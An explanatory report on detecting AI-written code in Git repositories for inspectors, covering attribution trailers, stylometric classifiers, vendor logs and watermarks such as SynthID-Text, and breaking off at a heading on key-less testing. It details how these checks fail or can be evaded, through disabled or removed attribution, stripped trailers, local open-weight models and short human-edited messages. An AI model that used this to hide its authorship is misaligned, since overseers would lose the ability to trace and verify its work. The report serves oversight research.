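Each tool leaves different traces, so an inspector needs a list of what to search for. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, compiled one for researchers who study GitHub. They read the agents' documentation, examined projects known to use the agents, and tested each candidate trace with searches and manual checks. They dropped traces that produced too many false matches. For example, the agent Aider often keeps its instructions in a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but many teams use that filename for instructions to human programmers.

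The paper counted about three dozen agents in October 2025. A companion study, *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), later reported that the list covered more than 50.

The October 2025 counts show how much depends on looking in the right place:

| Tool | Main trace | Matches on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's address in commits | 2.7 million |
| Codex | Label on pull requests | 2.3 million |
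| Codex | Branch name | 2.1 million |
| Codex | OpenAI's Codex address in commits | 305 |
| Copilot | Branch name | 338,000 |
| Cursor | Branch name | 209,000 |
| Cursor | "cursor" as author or co-author | 206,000 |

A search of commit messages alone would find a great deal of Claude Code's work and almost none of Codex's. The figures are rough because they can include false matches, and the same pull request can appear under both its label and its branch name. They also don't measure the number of projects or the amount of code. But the difference between 305 and more than two million is too large for these problems to explain.

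It also matters for an inspector who receives only a copy of the Git history. Labels and pull request discussions are on the hosting site, and teams commonly delete a branch after merging it. A company that used Codex heavily could hand over its complete commit history in good faith and still supply very little evidence of that use.

The list also goes out of date quickly. A file named AGENTS.md used to indicate Codex, but many agents now read it, so it shows only that a project has set up some agent. Cursor moved its instructions from a single file to a folder. Even a current list often fails to identify the model, because tools such as Copilot let users choose among models from several companies and don't record the choice. Robbes and colleagues name Aider as an exception that records the model.

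Older AI assistants that complete a line or a block as the programmer types are even harder to detect. Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether anyone used one. Classifiers also do worst on these short completions, so attribution records and classifiers tend to fail on the same code. Combining them would therefore help less than their separate error rates suggest.

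### How often the record is missing

Two large surveys of public projects found many that showed signs of a coding agent but had no trace of one in their commits. Robbes and colleagues report that this is true of over 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent. In *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched every commit in 4,738 established projects that contained configuration for at least one of five tools. They looked for known bot accounts, trailers and telltale phrases, and found 148,519 commits co-authored by AI in 3,392 of the projects. The other 1,346 had an agent set up but no commit that the search identified.

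Neither figure is a miss rate, because some of those teams may have tried an agent once and given up on it, while others may have used one every day without leaving a record. The surveys can't distinguish these cases because nobody knows how much of the code AI wrote. Galster and colleagues therefore treat their count of projects with AI commits as a lower bound.

Configuration files can also be missing. Robbes and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the projects with such files use Git settings to exclude all of them from the shared repository. If a team shared a file and later deleted it, the file would still be in the earlier commits, so an inspector has good reason to ask for the full history.

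Measuring a miss rate requires knowing who wrote every commit, which is nearly possible for one project. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2026) describes FormalFlow, a system of AI agents that translated a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Human supervisors set goals, resolved discrepancies between the code and the original paper, and checked the result, but language models wrote all the Lean code in the 126,367-line library and made every commit.

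The team then checked what the Git history showed:

| How the commit was marked | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-named account as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| Human account, with an agent as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| Human account, no agent named | 1,990 | 71.6% |
| Total | 2,778 | 100% |

The marks identified 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%), when they should have identified all of them. Anyone using the author field alone would have attributed 83% of the commits to people.

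Early in the project, the agents ran on the researchers' own computers, where they committed under the default Git identity and without trailers. This was not an attempt to hide the agents' work, and the team later gave them their own accounts and trailers.

The same thing happened in the discussions. Of the replies to automated reviewers' comments on particular lines of code, 782 came from user accounts, but Lu and colleagues report that agents running under the developers' credentials posted all of them. An inspector would have been wrong to treat any of these replies as a sign that people were supervising the agents closely.

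If 28.4% of AI-written commits normally carried an AI mark and human commits never did, finding no mark would multiply the odds of AI authorship by about 0.72. Odds of nine to one would fall to about six and a half to one. A missing mark would be even weaker evidence of human authorship than a pass from the classifier in the earlier example.

However, 28.4% is one project's figure and probably a poor guide to any other. Whether a commit carries a mark depends largely on how somebody set up the machine, so commits made under the same setup tend to be all marked or all unmarked. A company with well-configured tools might mark nearly everything its agents commit, while one that left the defaults on its engineers' machines might mark very little. Examining more commits from the same company wouldn't make its figure a better guide to other companies.

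For the same reason, counts of marked commits can mislead about trends. In Galster and colleagues' collection, the monthly number rose from near zero in early 2025 to over 40,000 by March 2026. AI use surely grew a lot in that time, but some of the rise could come from tools starting to mark their commits, and these data can't show how much.

### When the record credits an AI with human work

A trailer that appears to disclose AI use can be a false positive, as an episode in spring 2026 showed.

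In March 2026, Microsoft's widely used code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), gained an option to add "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits that involved AI-generated code. It was off by default. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, a member of the VS Code team approved a change on April 16 that turned the option on for everyone who hadn't chosen a setting, with no release note.

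The new default was the broadest option available and credited Copilot for any AI interaction, including a single accepted completion. That might be defensible under a rule that counts any AI involvement, but the credit is weak evidence of who wrote most of the commit. A bug in how the editor detected AI use also added the line to commits by people who hadn't used Copilot, and even by people who had switched off the editor's AI features.

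Most of these users could not have caught the trailer before committing, because the editor added it after they had finished with the message and it was visible only in the saved history. One developer deleted a message that Copilot had drafted, wrote a new one by hand, and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

The complaints were about both credit and consequences. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their employer hadn't approved. An engineer at a company under a ban on AI-written code would have the same worry about an inspector.

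Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologized on the forum Hacker News and said the aim had been to support something that some customers expected and other tools already did. According to Windows Central, he also confirmed that testing had caught the bug before the release. Microsoft fixed the detection and turned the option off by default again. According to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*, the reversal came in version 1.119.

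The fix didn't remove the false trailers already in people's commit histories. 3GPP, the body that sets mobile network standards, has a request on its code-hosting site, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to remove one such line from a commit and restore the proper message. The request also serves as a public explanation of the change. Without that explanation, someone who later compared the old and new histories would see only that somebody had deleted an AI credit, and could mistake the correction for concealment.

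Nobody seems to have counted the commits that wrongly credited Copilot, so the false positive rate of these trailers is unknown. It was presumably very low before April 16 and much higher for some weeks afterwards. An inspector should give little weight to a lone Copilot trailer from those weeks, especially if the person says they used VS Code, because the commit doesn't normally record which editor made it. A link to a session log would be much stronger evidence.

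### Records are optional

Everything described so far depends on users' cooperation. Several tools let users turn attribution off, and Robbes and colleagues found projects whose standing instructions tell the agent never to sign its commits. People who control a repository can also remove records later. Some have ordinary reasons for this, such as wanting a tidy history or not wanting to advertise a vendor in every commit message.

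AI developers have their own reasons to leave out attribution. Source code for Claude Code that leaked in 2026 described a mode for Anthropic's staff that left AI attribution out of their contributions to public repositories. Its stated purpose was to keep internal information, such as the code names of unreleased models, from becoming public. Critics objected that the volunteers who maintain those projects would be reviewing AI-written code without knowing it. The stated purpose doesn't seem to require omitting attribution, since a commit can credit an AI in general terms without revealing a code name. The case is relevant here because a limit on AI-driven AI research would cover companies like Anthropic.

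Some projects have their own rules for attribution. The Linux kernel's documentation asks contributors who used an AI tool to add an "Assisted-by" trailer that names the tool and the model version. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" trailer, which people use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. A human therefore remains responsible for each contribution, but the record of AI use depends on that person's honesty.

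Where a law or contract requires AI-written commits to be marked, leaving out the mark is itself a breach. An inspector then doesn't have to prove that the AI work was forbidden, only that somebody failed to declare it. Proving this still requires other evidence that an AI wrote the code.

### What would make a record stronger

The first improvement is to record AI involvement when the model produces the code. VS Code checked for it only at the time of the commit, and got it wrong. FormalFlow's early agents used whatever identity the computer supplied. Git AI avoids both problems because the agent reports each edit as it happens, but this depends on the agent reporting correctly. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* calls the resulting attribution accurate but gives no error rate. An independent test would be easy to run on a project like FormalFlow, where the true authorship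 is known.

The second is a digital signature. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the record and the lines it describes, and anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed since. Git already lets people sign commits, but if an agent works on an engineer's machine with the engineer's key, the signature will identify the engineer as the signer. A signature could show that a particular model wrote the code only if the service that runs the model held the key and the person who receives the output had no access to it.

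Such a signature would prevent mistakes like the one in VS Code, because the editor couldn't produce a valid Copilot signature for code that Copilot never wrote. It wouldn't help with the 1,990 unmarked commits in FormalFlow, because a signature protects an existing record from forgery and alteration but can't show that a record is missing.

Missing records are the bigger problem for an inspector, and the remedy is a second set of records that the code's author can't edit. The service that runs the model can log each request and the code it returns. An inspector with those logs could confirm that the session behind a marked commit took place. More usefully, they could search the repository for code that matches the logged output and find AI-written commits that carry no mark.

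Some coding tools already keep logs outside a project's Git history. Copilot's session links lead to logs that GitHub stores, and Robbes and colleagues note that Codex keeps detailed traces of its prompts and tool calls on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders can't read them. Such logs can add a lot to the Git record. In FormalFlow's Git history, fewer than a third of the commits were marked as involving AI, but the team recovered 56,089 records of model use, covering about 30 billion tokens for the project and some related preparatory work. That is around 238,000 tokens for each line of the finished library, which makes it very unlikely that people wrote most of the code.

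The FormalFlow logs were incomplete too. About 6.5 billion tokens had no surviving date, and two months of automated runs on GitHub had no token counts. The team assembled these records from its own tools. That is fine for a research paper but not for an inspection, because the company being inspected might prefer the logs to be incomplete.

Logs held by an outside vendor are better in that respect, but they cover only the vendor's models. If an engineer runs an open-weight model on the company's own machines, no outside log exists. A leading AI developer is in a similar position, because its engineers mostly use its own models on servers it controls. Even when the author of the code can't edit the logs, the author's employer may be able to.

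Commercial incentives may do more than regulation to get records kept. Companies that spend heavily on coding agents want to know whether the money is well spent, so they need to count the AI-written code that reaches their products. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to help demonstrate the return on investment from Codex, and Git AI now describes itself as part of OpenAI. A developer that tracks AI code line by line for its own accounts would have far better evidence than an inspector could get from the files. But a limit on AI-driven research would give that developer a reason to stop tracking, and if OpenAI were inspected, it would also own the software that keeps the record.

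## Recognising an agent's commits when the attribution record is missing

Coding agents have habits in how they write commit messages and change code. Stylometry uses these habits to infer who made a commit that has no attribution record. The best result so far comes from *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026), which trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents. The classifier identified the agent with a weighted F1 of 97.2%.

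This test contained no human work, but an inspector needs to separate agents from people. Studies that include human work have had much weaker results.

### Naming one of five known agents

The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. The agents were Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, and developers typically give them whole tasks. Ghaleb computed 53 measures for each pull request and dropped 12 that largely duplicated others.

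| Habit | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Commit messages | Length, number of lines, standard prefixes such as "fix:" |
| Pull request description | Length, bullet points, links, checklists |
| Size and spread of the change | Lines and files changed, how evenly the edits are spread |
| Layout and content of the code | Indentation, line length, comments, loops, conditionals |
| Timing | Hour and day of submission |

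Other researchers also measure vocabulary, meaning which words appear in the message and the code.

The classifier was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For a choice between agent and human, the outputs of the trees add up to a score S, and the estimated probability of an agent is

1 / (1 + e^(−S))

Suppose one tree adds 0.8 if the message is longer than 40 words and subtracts 0.3 otherwise, while another adds 0.4 if the commit changes more than 100 lines and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. A commit with a 73-word message and 30 changed lines scores 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 67%. With a 10-word message, the same change scores −0.4, a probability of about 40%. A real model has about a hundred trees, and one tree can test several measures together. To choose among five agents, the model computes a separate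 total for each and picks the agent with the highest total.

Identifying which of five agents wrote a pull request is easier than telling agents from people, because each agent is a single product with default behaviour. Copilot, for example, opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit titled "Initial plan". People have no shared template, and some of them write the way an agent does. The five-way classifier also has no "none of these" option, so it would assign any human pull request to one of the agents.

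The overall figure is also higher because Codex made 65% of the pull requests, and the classifier recognized nearly all of them. Claude Code made only 1.4%, and the classifier recognized 57% of those, mistaking most of the rest for Devin's.

Some of the evidence probably came from attribution marks such as trailers. The most useful measure was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and adding a trailer to a one-line message makes it multi-line. In a follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), Ghaleb removed the trailers and other marks before measuring. The multi-line share fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot.

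The follow-up also corrected the January paper, which had inferred from the importance of this measure that Codex writes long, multi-line messages. Codex's messages are actually unusually short. An importance score shows that a measure helps the classifier, but not whether the agent scores high or low on it.

### Adding people to the test

*AgenTag* compares the agents' pull requests with 6,618 that AIDev labels as human. It converts the text and code of each pull request into lists of numbers, then trains a network to place work by the same author close together. It assigns each new pull request to the group with the nearest center.

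Ghaleb reports that a detector achieved an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. It scored 0.85 using only the title and description, and 0.65 using only the code. The version using titles and descriptions scored 0.81 in a stricter test, limited to repositories that contained both agent and human work and that the detector had not trained on.

The code helped surprisingly little, given that stylometry of human programmers has relied mostly on code. *Git Blame Who?* (2017) tried to identify programmers from small fragments of their code, though *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) notes that accuracy on such fragments drops sharply in real repositories. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the agents' code, and none worked well for identifying which agent wrote it, possibly because model developers all train their agents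 to write conventional code.

Removing the agents' marks affected some agents much more than others. The table shows the F1 for identifying each agent from the text of its pull requests and commits, first with all marks present and then without trailers, links to the tool, vendor templates or the tool's name.

| Agent | Marks present | Marks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Copilot | 0.985 | 0.971 |
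| Devin | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 0.717 | 0.446 |

Claude Code's figure fell the most, partly because AIDev identifies Claude Code's pull requests by their trailer. A classifier that can see the trailer can label them from that alone.

### A test on 7.8 million commits

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the study closest to an inspector's problem. It covers 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 well-established public repositories and classifies each commit separately, whereas *AgenTag* classifies whole pull requests, which can contain commits by several authors.

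The commits come from three 15-month periods: 2020–21, before AI coding assistants; 2023–24, when assistants were common; and June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were committing code themselves. The main tests use the last period, which has about 2.65 million commits by humans, 141,034 by Claude Code, 27,179 by Copilot, and 1,548 by Cursor, Devin and Google's agent Jules combined.

Horikawa and colleagues identified Claude Code by its co-author trailer and the other four agents by their account names. They left out Codex because these rules don't identify its commits. They counted a commit as human if it had no recognized sign of AI help and didn't appear to come from an ordinary bot, such as one that updates dependencies.

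They then deleted lines that credited an agent, linked to its service or came from a vendor's template, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder, so the detectors couldn't rely on these explicit signs. They always tested on repositories that the detector had not trained on, so it couldn't succeed by learning one project's customs.

One detector was XGBoost with 32 measures like those in the first table, but without timing. Another used vocabulary. It gave each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the commit and falls with the number of other commits that contain it:

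weight = (uses in this commit) × log(all commits / commits containing the word)

A logistic regression then weighted each word by how strongly it points toward an agent or a person, and summed the weights. Agents made 5.9% of the commits in the test.

| Detector | AUROC | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 32 measures | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |
| Vocabulary of message and code | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
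| Vocabulary of message only | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| Vocabulary of code only | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |

In 10,000 such commits, 590 would be by agents. The detector with the highest precision would flag about 880, of which about 290 would be by agents and the other 590 or so would be labeled human, a false positive rate of about 6%. A flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by about eight, compared with 50 for the file detector in the earlier 10,000-file example.

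The gap between this study and *AgenTag* is smaller than it looks. *AgenTag* has an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced test. If its errors were evenly split, it would catch 89% of agents' pull requests and wrongly flag 11% of people's. At a base rate of 5.9%, its precision would then be about 34%.

Weighted F1 barely reflects this problem. The detector with 33.2% precision has a weighted F1 of 0.919, but labeling every commit as human would score about 0.912. XGBoost scores 0.875, which is below that baseline.

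OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a much more capable model, did only slightly better than XGBoost. On the same balanced sample of 4,000 commits, gpt-6-sol reached an AUROC of 0.802 when given 16 labeled examples, and XGBoost reached 0.783. At the real base rate, gpt-6-sol's precision would be about 14%.

### Long messages and large changes

Most of the evidence that an agent wrote a commit is in the commit message. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human message. When Horikawa and colleagues removed the message measures, XGBoost's AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group of measures made little difference. A detector that used only the message's word count and the numbers of lines and files changed reached 0.789, almost the same as the full version.

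To test whether the detectors relied on more than size, the researchers compared agent and human commits from the same repository, language and month, with messages and changes in the same size ranges. For example, both messages might have 51 to 200 words, and both commits might change 11 to 100 lines across two to five files. For Claude Code, XGBoost's AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to guessing, and the vocabulary detector's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Detection held up better for Copilot, with AUROCs on the matched commits of 0.692 for XGBoost and 0.737 for the vocabulary detector. The vocabulary of the code alone gave an AUROC of only 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot.

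A long commit message is evidence that an agent wrote the commit, as long as most people write short messages. But relying on length would lead to false accusations mainly against engineers who document their work carefully.

The detector largely identifies who wrote the commit message, which may not be who wrote the code. An engineer can commit an agent's code with a short message of their own, or write the code and have a model summarize it. An inspector who receives a plain folder of files, with no commit messages, would have only the weaker evidence in the code. Classifiers of single files have a similar weakness, since much of their signal comes from comments.

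Removing an agent's name from a commit message can leave other traces of the agent. Copilot's co-author trailer normally names a person, so it looks like an ordinary credit between colleagues. About 85% of the sampled Copilot messages had a co-author trailer, compared with 6% of the human ones. Leaving in those trailers and the "Initial plan" lines raised the vocabulary detector's AUROC for Copilot on the matched commits from 0.737 to 0.907. A detector with access to such lines can therefore score well mostly by recognising a vendor's template rather than a writing style.

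### Agents the detector has never seen

A leading AI developer may use agents it hasn't released, so an inspector's detector could be trained without any examples of their work. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by leaving one agent out of the training data, along with every repository where it appeared.

| Agent left out | XGBoost AUROC | Vocabulary AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
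| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| Cursor | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| Devin | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Jules | 0.921 | 0.835 |

The results for the last three agents look good but come from few commits, only 75 in Devin's case. They may also reflect the many Claude Code commits in the training data, which would train a detector to flag any long message. Vocabulary was the best evidence for agents in the training data but was nearly useless for Claude Code when it was left out.

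The threshold transferred even worse than the ranking. With a threshold chosen on the other four agents, XGBoost caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Whichever agent was left out, fewer than 7% of XGBoost's flags were correct.

*AgenTag* tries to detect new agents by measuring how far a pull request lies from the groups for known agents. It separated unseen agents from known ones with an AUROC of 0.837, but the comparison included no human work, so it doesn't show that an inspector could recognize an unknown agent among people. Ghaleb could also add a new agent from ten labeled pull requests without retraining the network. The resulting macro F1 across the five agents was 0.674, which is lower than with full training but perhaps useful if a company supplied samples from its internal agent.

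### Agents change their habits

Horikawa and colleagues also trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and tested it on each later month's commits without retraining. For Copilot, its AUROC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August.

The performance of detectors trained on newer commits dipped in the same months, so outdated training data can't be the main reason. A change in the form of Copilot's commits is a more likely reason. Many projects squash pull requests, combining each one's commits into a single commit whose message can list the original titles. In February 2026, 26.3% of Copilot's messages had an "Initial plan" line. By April only 8.8% did, though the share later recovered. Lists of titles became rarer and then more common again over the same period.

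Vendors also change their formats directly. GitHub, for example, added the session-log link to Copilot's commit messages in March 2026. One vendor can easily change a style across thousands of projects this way, and Robbes and colleagues expect datasets of agent activity to age faster than other software datasets for reasons like this. Nothing connects GitHub's change to the dip, and masking should have removed the link.

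Extending the end of the training data from June 2025 to July 2026 raised the vocabulary detector's AUROC for Claude Code from 0.631 to 0.801 on commits from August 2026. For Copilot, XGBoost showed no clear gain from the extra year of data.

A detector can also appear to improve just because an agent's commits become more common. With the June 2025 model and threshold, precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32.0% as the agent's share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The detector did not get better at ranking commits, and it caught at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month.

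### People change theirs too

The median human commit message grew from seven words in 2020–21 to nine in the latest period, and the median number of changed lines grew from 16 to 21. Both changes are small, but many repositories moved in the same direction. When Horikawa and colleagues used human commits from 2023–24 for comparison, XGBoost's AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.841. Older human commits are easier to distinguish from agents' commits, so a detector calibrated on them will appear to perform better than it does in use.

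*code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,074 repositories linked to scientific papers. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case (lowercase words joined by underscores, a style that language models favor) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) found that naming styles in newer public repositories had become more alike, with marked changes around 2023–24 in several programming languages.

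Neither study shows that people are copying AI. Some of the trends began before AI tools were common, and recent repositories contain AI-written code, which would shift the averages even if no one changed their habits. Copying would lead inspectors to make more false accusations, and unmarked AI code would make recent samples of "human" work unsafe for calibrating a detector.

*Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of student team projects, reports that the median number of commits per project rose from 63 in 2021 to 300 in 2025, with no clear trend in the size of each commit. On these projects, a detector based on how often people commit would have become badly outdated, while one based on the size of a change might have stayed accurate.

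### "Human" means unmarked

These error rates assume that the labels are right, but a commit or pull request is labelled human in these datasets if nobody found a sign of AI. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 pull requests labelled human in AIDev for explicit marks of AI use and found them in 334, or 5.0%. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab checked a sample of 200 in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) and estimated that AIDev had missed AI involvement in 5.5%. Neither check can find AI use that left no mark, so the true share is probably higher.

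The agent labels in AIDev are imperfect too. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 of its merged pull requests attributed to agents. They judged 67.1% to be the agent's work, 21.8% to be mixed and 6.2% to be human, with the rest unclear.

Agent commits mislabeled as human can make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose 5% of the human-labeled commits in the earlier 10,000 were by agents, and the detector flagged half of them, as it does with marked ones. About 235 of its 590 apparent false positives would then be correct, and its true precision would be about 60% instead of 33%. *AgenTag* gives some support for this. Of the 40 human-labeled pull requests that its detector scored as most agent-like, 14 disclosed AI use, although the disclosures weren't part of the detector's input.

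But the detector might not catch half of them. The researchers trained it on commits from which they had removed only the agent's marks, leaving everything else it had written, including its long messages. Engineers who use an agent without leaving a record may write their own messages or edit the code more heavily. Horikawa and colleagues say that detecting masked commits is a different task from detecting undisclosed AI use, and that they don't know which way the wrong labels bias their results.

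Searching for more marks helps only up to a point. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several kinds of marks across 180 million repositories and still treat their total as a lower bound. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) recommends that datasets keep the raw signals behind each label and record which version of the rules produced it, so that later researchers could separate changes in how people work from changes in labeling. Measuring the error rates better would require recent commits from engineers who were observed at work, which none of these studies has.

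### Ranking commits and proving authorship

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detector scores can help decide which commits to review first but can't establish who wrote them. Among the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% were by agents, more than five times the overall share. An inspector with time to question engineers about only a few hundred commits would find many more agent commits with that list than with a random sample. But the list would contain only 5.3% of all the agents' commits, and about two-thirds of its entries would be labeled human.

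A dispute over an open-source media player shows how hard it can be to prove that an agent wrote a commit. A contributor submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent's mark on any commit. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the comment. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion, and nothing in the commits settles which account is right.

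The maintainer didn't need to settle whether an agent wrote the contribution, because a project can turn one down for almost any reason. For projects that do need to know, Horikawa and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure, for example by automatically checking each commit for a trailer. An inspector alleging a breach would need evidence from outside the commit, such as session logs from the agent the engineer is said to have used.

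## Watermarks in generated code

A watermark is a pattern that someone deliberately adds to a model's output, in places where the model could have written several things equally well. A secret key determines the pattern, and checking for it normally requires the key. A coding agent's long commit messages, by contrast, are a by-product of how its developer built it and may disappear with the next version.

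A watermark protects against false accusations much better than a classifier does. A classifier's false positive rate comes from tests on human code that may not resemble the code under inspection. With a good watermark, the rate can mostly be calculated, because a person who doesn't know the key can match the pattern only by chance. But watermark detection can miss AI code, because code leaves little room for a mark, rewriting can remove it, and plenty of AI code never had one.

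### The green-list method

Much of the research builds on a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed for prose. It works during generation, one token at a time:

1. A program combines a secret key with the preceding token, or the last few tokens, to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is γ, often a half.
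3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more probable.
4. The program draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The lists change from one position to the next, so the method doesn't consistently favor any particular word. To check a text, a detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, but not the model itself.

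If the detector examines T tokens and G of them are green, it computes

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the green token count and the count expected by chance. With T = 200 tokens and a green fraction of γ = 0.5, chance gives about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so a text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of about 4.2. Unwatermarked text scores above 4 about three times in 100,000. In 10,000 human-written files, a threshold of 4 would therefore produce an average of 0.3 false alarms, compared with 100 for a classifier with a 1% false positive rate.

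The calculation treats each token as an independent trial, but tokens in repetitive text are not independent. If "loss" is green after "train_", every later "train_loss" in the file adds another green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once. An inspector would need that correction for training code because it constantly repeats names and boilerplate.

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token prose passages at a threshold of 4.

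### Why predictable code carries a weak mark

The constant δ matters only where more than one next token is plausible. If two tokens are equally likely and one is green, a δ of 2 raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%. But after `optimizer.zero_`, a model might give "grad" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "grad" is red and every other token is green, the same δ lowers its probability only to 99.3%. The program keeps working, but that token doesn't help detect the watermark, because it is green or red by chance whoever wrote it.

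If only 40 of the 200 tokens are free to vary and 80% of those are green, they contribute 32 green tokens. The other 160 contribute about 80 by chance, so the expected total is 112, which gives a z of about 1.7. A threshold set at that score would catch about half of such marked files, but it would also flag about one in 22 human-written files.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer files. With the same mix of free and fixed tokens, the expected z grows with the square root of the length, reaching 4 at about 1,100 tokens and 5.4 at 2,000, which might be a 200-line training script. But if the model wrote only 60 of those 200 lines, the expected z for the whole file falls to about 1.6. Short completions inside human code are therefore hard to detect with watermarks, as they are with classifiers and attribution records.

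### Marking only the tokens that can vary

SWEET, the scheme in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), ignores predictable tokens. At each position it computes the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when several tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. It watermarks only positions where the entropy is above a threshold, and its detector counts only those positions. In the example, the detector would find 32 green tokens out of 40, raising z from 1.7 to (32 − 20)/√10, or about 3.8.

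The disadvantage is that the detector must run a model over the code again to work out which positions were free. The published algorithm also takes the original prompt as input, which an inspector usually won't have.

STONE does not mark the tokens that form a program's syntax, such as keywords and operators. A detector can recognize these tokens without running the model. A later scheme, in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026), also marks syntax tokens but favors green tokens more strongly among names and literal values.

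Choi and colleagues re-tested STONE on short solutions from a three-billion-parameter model, after correcting three errors in the released code. STONE detected 42.8% of the watermarked solutions at a 1% false positive rate and 60.4% at a 5% rate. They attribute the low detection rates mainly to how short the solutions were, so STONE may do better on full training scripts. Limited renaming or changes to the code's form lowered detection at the 1% false positive rate only slightly, to about 40%.

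Much of the detectable watermark can also be in the explanations that come with code. In *Code Acrostic* (2025), Lin, Xin and colleagues compared detection on a small model's complete answers with detection on the code alone. SWEET's detection rate was 87.2% on complete answers but only 16.5% on code alone. The rate for their own scheme, which marks tokens that follow certain cue words, fell from 85.4% to 34.8%. The complete answers included paragraphs of explanation that an engineer wouldn't save in a code file, so the figures for code alone are probably a better guide to how well detection would work on the files an inspector examines.

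### SynthID-Text and the models that use it

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, replaces the green list with a tournament. It draws several candidates for the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. The key and the preceding few tokens determine a score for each candidate in each round. Each round keeps the higher-scoring candidate from each pair, and the last one left becomes the next token. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

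Predictable code weakens the tournament watermark, as it does the green list. After `optimizer.zero_`, nearly every candidate would be "grad", so "grad" would win whatever its score.

According to Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*, Claude models launched since August 2, 2026 support watermarking, and the mark applies to all the text they generate, including through Claude Code and the API. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text with undisclosed settings. By November 8, Anthropic also listed two earlier models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, as watermarked.

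According to Android Authority, Anthropic says code offers less scope for watermarking because it often has to be exact. Anthropic has promised a detection service, but news.baeke.info (2026) still described it as forthcoming on November 21. Until outsiders can use the service, they can't measure how many Claude-written files it would catch.

Anthropic introduced its text watermark to comply with European transparency rules but applies it worldwide (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026). The EU's AI Act will require a similar feature from all AI vendors, according to Davison's *Anthropic to add watermarking to Claude content* (2026). Google has used SynthID on Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), but that doesn't establish whether the watermark is detectable in Gemini's code.

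A Claude watermark would also show only that somebody used some AI, not whether Claude wrote the work. Axios points out that people who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own press releases could end up with an AI mark on them. According to news.baeke.info, the mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. An engineer who wrote a training loop and had Claude restructure it could likewise end up with marked code.

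### Testing for a watermark without the key

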